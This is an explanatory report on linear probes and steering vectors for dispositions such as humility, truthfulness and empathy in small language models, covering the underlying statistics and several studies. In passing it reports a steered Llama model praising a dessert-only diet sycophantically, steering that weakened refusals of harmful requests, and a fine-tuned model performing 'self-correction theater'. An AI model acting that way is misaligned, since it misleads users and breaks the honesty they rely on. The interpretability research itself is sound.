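# Linear probes for cognitive dispositions in small language models

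## Dispositions, hidden states and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a neural network. In a language model, the probe takes a list of numbers that the model computes while processing a text and outputs a score for some property of the text, such as whether it is in French or whether the statement in it is true. Since about 2023, researchers have also used probes to look for traits of the model itself, such as humility, curiosity, the habit of checking its own work, or a willingness to stand firm when a user pushes back. They hope that each trait corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, so that an engineer could measure the trait and then change it by shifting the numbers along that direction.

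### What counts as a disposition

*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) defines a disposition as a behavioural tendency that is stable across tasks and independent of the model's accuracy on any of them. Two models with the same ability can therefore differ in disposition. Both might solve 70% of a set of programming problems, while only one checks edge cases and flags uncertainty. Sadasivan lists seven dispositions: eager, deliberate, adversarial (towards the model's own output), curious, self-improving, humble and persistent.

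Humility is a useful example of a disposition because it has a fairly exact meaning. A humble model hedges when, and only when, it is likely to be wrong. If a model puts "I may be mistaken" in front of every answer, a reader can't use the hedge to tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

A probe trained to detect humility can mistakenly detect topic, factual accuracy or style instead. Topic is distinct from humility because an essay about humility in medieval monasteries can be written arrogantly. Factual accuracy is also distinct, since a model can be wrong about the boiling point of ethanol with or without a hedge. Style, meaning the surface wording, is the hardest to separate because humility appears in text as hedging phrases.

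Sadasivan measured the difference on Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model with about 2.3 billion effective parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The model answered 100 prompts about French cuisine. Each response got one score for content, against a checklist of facts it should contain, and a separate score for delivery, assertive or hedged. Of the 58 correct responses, 53 (91.4%) were assertive, as were 38 of the 42 wrong ones (90.5%). The rate for wrong responses minus the rate for correct ones is −0.009, whereas a model that hedged more when it was wrong would give a strongly negative number. (Sadasivan set −0.15 as the bar for a useful intervention.) With only 42 wrong responses, the true gap could easily be ten points away from the measured one, so the experiment does not rule out that Gemma's hedges carry some information about correctness, though they clearly don't carry much.

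In a second experiment from the same work, a model learned the style of self-correction without the disposition. Sadasivan fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model from Alibaba, on 1,085 examples in which larger models displayed the desired habits. The small model picked up phrases like "let me reconsider". But when a scripted user told it that its first answer was wrong, it recovered 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% before the training. Sadasivan calls this self-correction theater. A probe that responds to such phrases would give this model a high score for self-checking.

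In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction between concepts, which a model can describe, and functions, which it carries out. To find a concept, they show the model a text and ask how much of the concept it contains. To find a function, they compare a run in which the model performs it with one in which it does not. They also distinguish truthfulness, which compares a model's assertions with the facts, from honesty, which compares them with the model's own beliefs. Dispositions belong with the functions, since a model may be able to say which of two paragraphs is humbler and still assert everything it writes with 91% confidence.

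### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so each token's vector keeps the same number of entries while accumulating contributions from the layers. This running total is called the residual stream. Course notes from the Bau Lab credit the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The stream also carries information between layers. In two models that *Talking Heads* examines, early layers write features into a few directions in the stream and later layers read them.

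Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token can collect information from all the others. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as the reason for recording the stream at the last token.

A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in much of the early work, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 100-token response produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers. Anyone who fits a probe has to choose which hidden states to use, and for a disposition this choice affects what the probe can measure. The last token of the prompt comes before the response, so a probe there can at best predict the model's behavior. By the last token of the response, the behavior is over, and a probe may just pick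 up traces of the wording. Zou and colleagues use every token of the response when they study functions, reasoning that the model has to engage with the function at each step.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to probe a particular model for humility. The researcher runs the model on a few hundred texts and saves one hidden state from each, at a fixed layer and token position. Each state then needs a label. The labels can come from a contrast set, which consists of pairs of texts written so that one shows humility and the other does not. Or they can be behavioural labels, which a judge assigns by reading the model's own response. Contrast sets take much less work, but behavioural labels are closer to what "disposition" means.

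The next step is to find the weights. Logistic regression, the usual choice, models the probability that a hidden state $h$ belongs to the humble class as

$$p(\text{humble} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w \cdot h$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$. Fitting adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. Since $w$ has one entry for each coordinate of $h$, it is itself a direction in the same space, and the probe's score measures how far a hidden state lies along it.

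The mean difference gets a direction with no fitting at all. Average the hidden states of the humble examples, average those of the others, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

The score of a new state $h$ is $v \cdot h$. The mean difference depends only on the examples' averages, while logistic regression also depends on how the examples scatter around them, so the two methods can give quite different directions on the same data.

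Finally, the researcher scores examples that were not used in the fitting. This step is necessary because, with 4,096 coordinates and 100 examples, some direction will almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Alain and Bengio (2016) warned in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that a probe that overfits in this way gives meaningless measurements.

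Sadasivan's probe reads the last layer's residual stream at the final token of prompt plus response. A standard scaler puts all coordinates on the same scale, and logistic regression then learns from 100 labelled responses. The test uses responses to 193 new prompts written by a separate language model. This is a harder test than holding back part of the original batch, because prompts from one batch tend to share quirks of wording and subject that a probe can exploit. Many researchers also run control tasks, in which they repeat the procedure with meaningless labels to see how well a probe scores when there is nothing to find.

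### The AUROC

Papers report most probe results as an AUROC (sometimes written AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three humble responses score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three responses without humility score 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5. There are nine ways to pair a positive with a negative. The 2.1 is higher than all three negative scores, and the 0.9 and 0.4 are each higher than all but the 1.2. The positive therefore scores higher in 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A tie would count as half.

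Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0. A value clearly below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the examples backwards. This can happen on new data when the probe relies on something, such as prompt length, that correlates positively with the trait in the training data but negatively in the test data. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it, and there is no threshold to choose.

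AUROC is also useful when the data are imbalanced, where accuracy is misleading. If 95 of 100 test responses lack the trait, a probe that gives every response the same low score is 95% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Steering

A probe leaves the model alone. Steering changes it while it runs, by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive multiplier $\alpha$ should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, give an example with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They suggested to Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert at every meal. When they added the sycophancy vector at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2, the model called this a great idea. With a multiplier of −2, it declined to recommend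 the diet and mentioned the sugar. They also found that larger multipliers damage the quality of the text, which limits how far the multiplier can be increased.

A visible change in a model's output is weak evidence by itself that the model has acquired a particular disposition. If a vector raised Gemma's rate of hedging from 9% to 50% on correct and wrong answers alike, a count of hedging phrases would suggest a huge success. But humility consists in asserting correct answers more often than wrong ones, and the gap between those two rates would still be zero. The model would only have become timid. A proper test of a humility vector therefore requires knowing which answers were wrong.

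### From image networks to traits

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image classifiers, comparing them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places without disturbing anything. In the image network ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, improving at nearly every step. Language researchers then used probes to study grammar and later facts, such as the latitude of a city or the truth of a statement. Work on traits followed in 2023. Zou and colleagues looked for directions for honesty, emotion and power-seeking, and insisted on testing whether these directions could be used to control a model as well as read its state. Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction or modification). Each vector was a mean difference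 over hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice answers that differed only in the final letter, A or B. The results were uneven. On Llama 2 13B, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

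Most of that work used models of 7 billion parameters or more. Here, a small language model has up to about 4 billion parameters. Sadasivan's five have 0.6 to 2.3 billion and come from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM2 families. People study small models partly because developers want to run them on phones and other devices where a larger model won't fit. The usual way to get good habits out of a model is a long system prompt of standing instructions, but on such devices the prompt takes up scarce context and breaks easily. A direction that could be read or added with almost no extra computation would be very useful there. Small models are also quick to experiment on. Sadasivan estimates that reproducing the probe study from scratch takes about 30 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. A result about trait directions at 7 billion parameters may not hold at 1 billion, or the reverse, so each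 size has to be tested separately.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Its best-known illustration comes from older work on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all or nearly all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is almost certainly false. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures.

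Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the weak version has the opposite problem. Nothing can refute it, because any feature that fails the test can be counted as an exception. They propose that researchers state the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. In one case they cite, linear probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the experimenters relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. If a probe for humility performs poorly, then, the model might have no such direction, or the experimenter might have defined humility in a way that doesn't match how the model represents it.

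Talk of "a humility direction" also tends to run together three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the trait from the hidden states. A high AUROC on fresh prompts supports only this claim. It does not show that the model learned anything about the trait in training. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through the layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

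The claim that the trait has its own direction needs further evidence. Hard questions lead to more mistakes and more hedging, so a probe that tracked only difficulty could do well as a humility probe. Ruling that out requires comparing the direction with those for difficulty, length, tone and the other virtues. A small overlap between "humility" and "curiosity" is only weak evidence that they are distinct, because, as Lee and colleagues note, even two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Some overlap is also unavoidable when a model has more features than dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can hold under the hypothesis may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, while a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. This overlap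 can cause side effects when steering a model. Braun cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

Engineers care most about the claim that moving the hidden states along the direction changes what the model does. Successful decoding doesn't establish this because, as Lee and colleagues point out, decoding concerns how a representation forms, while steering concerns whether the rest of the network uses it. The best-known theorem linking the two, by Park and colleagues, covers only a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions and the strongest steering in the middle layers. Zou and colleagues therefore treat a successful reading as evidence of correlation and call for an intervention before any causal claim. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) supports this caution, finding that trained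 probes pick up predictive directions that have little effect downstream.

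## Why a direction that reads a trait may fail to change it

The direction that best detects a trait is often not the one that best changes it, and fairly simple statistics explains much of the difference. A probe's weights are themselves a direction, so a fitted probe can also be used for steering. Zou and colleagues did something close to this, steering with the same vectors they used for reading.

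### Perfect separation can be trivial

The previous section warned that a probe can fit even random labels when examples are few, and a theorem makes this exact. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. For $p$ points in $N$ dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number is

$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If a boundary that separates a given labelling of the old points can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p, N-1)$ of the old labellings produce two, and $C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$. Repeating this step gives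 the formula.

When $p$ is no larger than $N$, the sum comes to $2^{p-1}$ and the total to $2^p$, which is every possible labelling. This holds as long as the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments, such as three on one line. A constant term $b$ lets a probe place its boundary away from the origin, which has the same effect as adding one dimension. So a probe can separate any labelling of up to $d + 1$ examples with $d$ coordinates each. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the line cannot separate the two labellings that group opposite corners.

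Suppose a researcher has 52 labelled responses from a small model with 1,536 coordinates per hidden state. There are about 4.5 quadrillion ways to label 52 responses, and a linear probe can fit every one of them. Even with 3,074 responses, it could fit half of all possible labellings. The section on behavioural labels describes a probe for capitulation, or giving in to a user who pushes back, that overfitted in this way.

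Because the activation space has many more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions separate the 52 examples, and the fitting method picks one. Even a probe that does well on new prompts may not provide a useful direction for steering.

### The best detector

Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference between the two classes, and let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, a table of how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same class and how strongly the coordinates vary together. A probe with weights $w$ gives the two classes average scores that differ by $w \cdot \Delta\mu$. The scores within each class have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. A good detector needs a large difference and a small variance, so in the 1930s the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed maximising

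$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Sigma w \propto \Delta\mu$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

This is the Fisher discriminant. If both classes have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no other score achieves a higher AUROC, and logistic regression approaches the same direction as the number of examples grows. The discriminant points in the same direction as the mean difference when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of hidden states.

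A hidden state with two coordinates is enough to show the effect. Suppose that humble examples average 1 higher than the others on the first coordinate and the same on the second, so $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. One could imagine that the first coordinate rises with humility and with the difficulty of the question, and the second with difficulty alone. Then

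$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best probe takes the first coordinate and subtracts 0.9 times the second. The average scores of the two classes still differ by 1, because the second coordinate has the same average in both. But the variance falls from 1 to $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$, because most of the variation due to difficulty cancels. The classes are now $1/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.29$ standard deviations apart instead of 1. For Gaussian scores with equal spread, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ is this separation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC is about 0.95 for the best probe and 0.76 for the mean difference.

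These numbers favor the probe for reading the trait, but its cosine with the mean difference is only 0.74. Steering with a push of length 1 along the probe direction moves the state by 0.74 along the coordinate on which the classes differ and by −0.67 along the one on which they don't. If the second coordinate does encode difficulty, the later layers would then process the question as an easier one, which could work against making the model more humble.

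The push also produces an unusual state. Within each class, the two coordinates rise and fall together, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Adding $(1, -0.9)$ changes the gap by 1.9, which is more than four standard deviations, compared with 1, or a little over two standard deviations, for the mean difference.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In one example, the first sensor picks up a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers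 the brain signal exactly, so the filter is $(1, -1)$. Its weights are equally large on both sensors, although the second contains none of the signal, so a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

They also prove that a filter $w$ for a single signal has exactly one corresponding pattern, proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data. For the probe $(1, -0.9)$, this gives $(1, 0)$, the mean difference. So the two vectors can describe the same signal, with the probe extracting it and the mean difference giving the direction in which it appears. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, so a pattern seems the natural choice.

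Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, offer another argument for the mean difference. Given pairs of hidden states $h_+$ and $h_-$, with and without the trait, they look for the single vector $v$ that minimises the average of $\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$. The answer is the average of $h_+ - h_-$, for the same reason that the mean of a list of numbers minimises the total squared distance to them. The theorem is correct, but it covers only how close the shifted states $h_- + v$ come to their targets $h_+$, not how the shift affects the model's behaviour.

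To see what is missing, let $g$ be the gradient of some measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds that the next word begins a hedge. The gradient lists how fast the measure changes as each coordinate of the hidden state rises. For a small push along $v$, the behaviour changes by about

$$\alpha \, (g \cdot v)$$

Among directions of equal length, $g$ is the most effective. But the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference are computed only from hidden states and labels, not from $g$. If $g = (1, 0)$ in the two-coordinate example, the mean difference steers best and the probe has 74% of its effect. If $g = (0, 1)$, the mean difference does nothing and the probe pushes the behaviour the wrong way. If the later layers happen to cancel difficulty just as the probe does, so that $g$ points along $(1, -0.9)$, the probe steers best. Finding out which case applies requires running the model.

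Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13 towards seven behaviours, using either the mean difference or the weights of a trained classifier. The mean difference worked better for all seven. For corrigibility, the average probability of the desired answer was 86% with the mean difference and 79% with the classifier. For self-awareness, it was 65% and 40%. However, the two kinds of vector had different lengths. Im and Li tuned a multiplier for each, but only up to 3, and in their own illustration the classifier's vector points roughly the right way but is much too short. Some of the gap may therefore come from weaker steering with the classifier's vector.

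### Sadeghi and Becker's comparison

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dealt with this problem by comparing directions at an equal side effect. They also tested a whole family of directions that runs from one candidate to the other:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, the term $\lambda I$ dominates the covariance and $w_\lambda$ becomes the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the correction for correlated variation grows, and with enough data the direction approaches the Fisher discriminant. A positive $\lambda$ is also needed because a covariance matrix for thousands of coordinates has no inverse when it is estimated from fewer examples than coordinates. Values of $\lambda$ are given in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate,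 so $\lambda = \tau$ is a moderate correction and $\lambda = 100\tau$ a slight one.

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and the main experiments used one layer a little before the middle of each. For truthfulness, the probe classified true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in the difference between the log-likelihood of the true answer and that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe classified 2,000 Yelp reviews. The steering prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the shift in the odds between eight positive words, such as "great", and eight negative ones.

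To measure the side effect, they ran each model on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences with and without the push and compared its predictions of the next token. The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities of token $v$ without and with steering. It is zero when steering leaves the predictions unchanged. For each model and concept they fixed a small average divergence, between 0.0013 and 0.0028, and read off every direction's steering effect at the strength that produced it. A direction therefore couldn't win merely by disturbing the model more.

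Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where the AUROC on held-out examples was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The contrast was clearest in Gemma. Its mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, hardly better than guessing, yet steering along it changed the model's answers substantially.

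The table gives each model's best AUROC, then the steering effect of the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ as a share of the mean difference's effect. The last column comes from a control in which the probe and the steering experiment used matching texts.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Steering at $\lambda = \tau$, original texts | Steering at $\lambda = \tau$, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
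| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

The apparent reversal for Gemma (130%) arises mostly because the matched version dropped an instruction from the prompt, which cut the mean difference's own effect by two thirds. Even there, the best steering directions lay between $3\tau$ and $10\tau$, closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

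Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each of the three models for both concepts, giving 60 combinations. In 59 of them, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for probing. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The 60 results are not independent, since they come from only three models and two datasets, but an unlucky choice of layer would not easily explain such a consistent pattern.

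Much of the failure comes from the angle between the probe direction and the mean difference. At $\lambda = \tau$, the cosine between them was between 0.25 and 0.46, an angle of 63 to 76 degrees. That is far more overlap than two random directions would have in thousands of dimensions, but well below the 0.74 of the two-coordinate example. The side-effect budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as large along the probe direction, which made up for only part of the loss. The experimenters tested the prediction that a direction steers only through its component along the mean difference, or in the terms used above, that $g$ is parallel to $\Delta\mu$. The correlation between the predicted and measured steering curves was between 0.91 and 1.00. For Llama's truthfulness probe, the predicted effect was 38% and the measured effect was 21%. At $10\tau$, the predicted effect of 74% matched the measurement.

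It is less clear whether an intermediate direction can beat the mean difference. For sentiment, the best intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference on held-out data. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, there was no clear advantage at the main layer. One did appear at some other layers, and also in Llama and Qwen when the experimenters rotated the hidden state instead of adding to it. The rotation result is hard to interpret because the rotation was triggered more readily for some directions than for others. The mean difference is a sensible default for steering, but these results don't show that it is the best direction.

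The smallest of the three models in this experiment has twice as many parameters as the largest model this report counts as small, and the experiment defines truthfulness and sentiment as properties of a text the model reads rather than dispositions of the model. When examples are scarce, a probe fitted by ordinary logistic regression may also point in a different direction from every member of the family. The algebra of filters and patterns applies at any scale, but only an experiment can show whether the gap is as wide for curiosity in a 1-billion-parameter model.

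Across 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality, Braun found that steering Llama 2 7B Chat worked more reliably when the positive and negative examples were better separated along the mean difference. This need not conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's result, because Braun compared behaviours using one type of direction, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same concept. A high AUROC along the mean difference may help an engineer guess which traits will respond to steering, but a higher AUROC along another direction is a poor reason to use that direction instead. Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. This fits Im and Li's theorem, since an average shift is a good summary only if the individual shifts resemble one another.

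### Steering towards "I don't know"

Another experiment by Sadeghi and Becker studies something closer to a disposition. They asked the three models 4,000 factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with some randomness. The positive examples for the "unknown" direction were the questions that the model never answered correctly. The labels therefore came from the model's own behaviour, but the model already abstained on 68 to 92% of the positive examples.

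Steering along the mean difference made the models abstain more on uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeated in at most two of the five samples. Abstention on these errors rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random direction with the same side effect. On correct answers, steering raised abstention by 7, 3 and 1 points. This is an improvement in humility as the previous section defined it, because abstention rose much more on uncertain errors than on correct answers. But steering had little effect on confident errors, which matter most. The model repeated these wrong answers in at least four of the five samples, and abstention on them rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points, about as much as on correct answers.

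The gap between reading and steering was also narrowest for "unknown", the concept closest to a disposition. The probe direction had 73 to 100% of the mean difference's effect on uncertain errors, and it produced clearly less abstention overall than the mean difference only in Llama. This is only one concept, which is too little evidence to expect the same of other dispositions.

The two directions can also be used together. In one test, experimenters used the probe to pick out questions the model would probably get wrong and applied the mean difference only to those. In Llama, this reduced the loss on correct answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. Steering every question more weakly, with the same loss on correct answers, kept slightly less of the gain than selective steering in Llama and Gemma, and about half as much in Qwen.

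### Carrying a direction to another model

If directions transferred between models, an engineer could find them in a large model and reuse them in a small one. Models have different coordinates, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps that predict one model's hidden states from another's, using 12,800 neutral texts. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes through the map from model A to model B. A probe has to travel differently. To use A's probe in B, one maps B's hidden state back into A and scores it there:

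$$w_A \cdot (M_{B \to A}\, h_B) = (M_{B \to A}^\top w_A) \cdot h_B$$

How a vector is carried from one model to another strongly affects how well it steers. Gemma's mean difference, carried forward as a displacement, steered the other two models 62 to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences did. The same vector had almost no effect when the experimenters carried it over as if it were a probe.

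When each direction was transferred by its proper route, a transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. A transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison somewhat favors the probes, because an AUROC near 1.0 changes little even when the separation drops considerably. Measured in standard deviations, the probes kept 65 to 79% of the target probe's separation, which was still the larger share in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much worse than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the experimenters' preset thresholds. The results suggest that a probe that transfers well doesn't guarantee a steering vector that does, but they provide no evidence about transfer into a model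 of 1 or 2 billion parameters.

### Information that the model does not use

The hidden state may also contain information about the trait that the rest of the model doesn't use. The gradient term $g \cdot v$ would then be zero or close to it, however well a probe along $v$ separates the classes.

The simplest case is a probe at the last token of a finished response. It may detect traces of an earlier hedge almost perfectly, but changing those traces would not alter the response, because the model only has to end the text.

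The layer sweep by Sadeghi and Becker may be an example. In Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Steering along the mean difference changed the gap in log-likelihood between true and false answers by 0.455 at layer 10 but by only 0.011 at layer 28. In Gemma, the steering effect fell from 0.561 at layer 21 to 0.033 at layer 42, while the AUROC stayed near 0.95. One interpretation is that the models use truthfulness in the middle layers, and the later layers retain a trace of it that no longer affects the answer.

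The sentiment vector had its largest effect at layer 28 of Llama, so that layer is not simply too late for steering. But the sentiment test measured only the next word, which steering at a late layer can change directly, while the truthfulness test added up the likelihood of whole answers. How a direction lines up with the model's output vocabulary may also matter (see the section on layer-by-layer comparisons). The choice of direction may contribute to the failure too. At layer 20 of Qwen, steering with the mean difference changed the truthfulness measure by 0.125, while steering with a direction closer to the probe changed it by 0.302. One failed steering vector therefore does not show that a model makes no use of the information.

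## Studies that train probes on prompts written to show a trait

Most studies that report a clean direction for a trait use a contrast set, made up of paired texts that differ in whether they show the trait, and their methods are similar. To look for humility, an experimenter might have a language model answer 50 questions twice, once as a modest scholar and once as a know-it-all. The experimenter then trains a probe on the small model's hidden states for 35 of the pairs and tests it on the other 15. The probe often ranks those 30 answers by humility almost perfectly.

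Each text is labelled by the instruction that produced it, so nobody has to judge the answers. Both answers in a pair address the same question, so the probe can't tell them apart by topic, but other clues remain. The modest answer may contain the word "humble". The instruction may also still be in the model's context when the experimenter records the hidden state, and then the probe can succeed by detecting the instruction alone. Even without these clues, the two answers differ in tone, which the probe could also use.

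Held-out pairs from the same batch as the training pairs contain the same clues. In *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025), a probe for metacognition (roughly, awareness of one's own knowledge and thinking) reached near-optimal accuracy on held-out examples from an 8-billion-parameter model. But the experimenters had instructed the model to show strong or weak metacognition in both the training and the held-out examples.

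### Empathy in three models

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, defined empathy in action as a willingness to set a task aside to help someone, even if this means doing worse on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts based on five game scenarios, including one in which an agent collecting coins sees one person harass another. One system prompt asked for compassion even if it reduced efficiency, and the other asked for efficiency above all.

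Cadile then ran the texts through three other models: Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B, and Dolphin (a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training). Cadile averaged the hidden states over each text, computed the mean difference from 35 pairs at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and tested it on the other 15 pairs.

| Model | AUROC, worst to best layer | Correlation with human ratings of 12 responses | Average steering success |
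|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.960 to 1.000 | 0.71 | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 to 1.000 | −0.06 | 65.3% |
| Dolphin | 0.969 to 0.996 | 0.18 | 94.4%, adding empathy only |

The test set is small, with fifteen empathic texts and fifteen others. These make 225 comparisons, so an AUROC of 0.996 means the probe got one of them wrong. Choosing the best of five layers on the same test pairs inflates the result, though not by much for Phi-3, whose worst layer scored 0.960. The 50 pairs cover five scenarios, so most of the test pairs probably describe situations that also appear in the training pairs.

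Cadile compared the Phi-3 probe with 100 random directions. Their AUROCs averaged 0.50, as expected, but had a standard deviation of 0.24. Samples of this size would have given about 0.11 if the two groups of texts had been alike. The wider spread suggests that the groups differ so broadly that even a random direction often separates them, with either group scoring higher. Five per cent of the random directions scored above 0.857. Trait words alone can't explain the Phi-3 probe's score, which was still 1.0 after Cadile removed 41 empathy-related words from the test texts. The texts also differ in content, and an assistant that talks about optimising its coin collection is easy to tell from one that comforts a victim even without those words.

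The correlation of 0.71 is the study's most interesting result because it concerns responses that Phi-3 wrote itself. A human rated 12 of them as 0, 1 or 2 for empathy, and the ratings tended to rise with the probe's scores. But with only 12 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.91. The probe also came from layer 8, although layer 12 had done best on the written pairs. Cadile describes the responses as synthetic and leaves tests on actual gameplay to future work, so the responses may not show how Phi-3 behaves by default.

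There is another reason for caution. The 12 scores ranged from −24 to −10, a spread of 14, while the empathic and unempathic test texts differed by only 2.6 on average at that layer. Something besides the contrast in the training pairs must therefore account for much of the variation. (Cadile suggests that the negative scores mean the probe detects an absence of task focus. But the scores have no constant term, so zero has no special meaning and the sign tells us nothing.)

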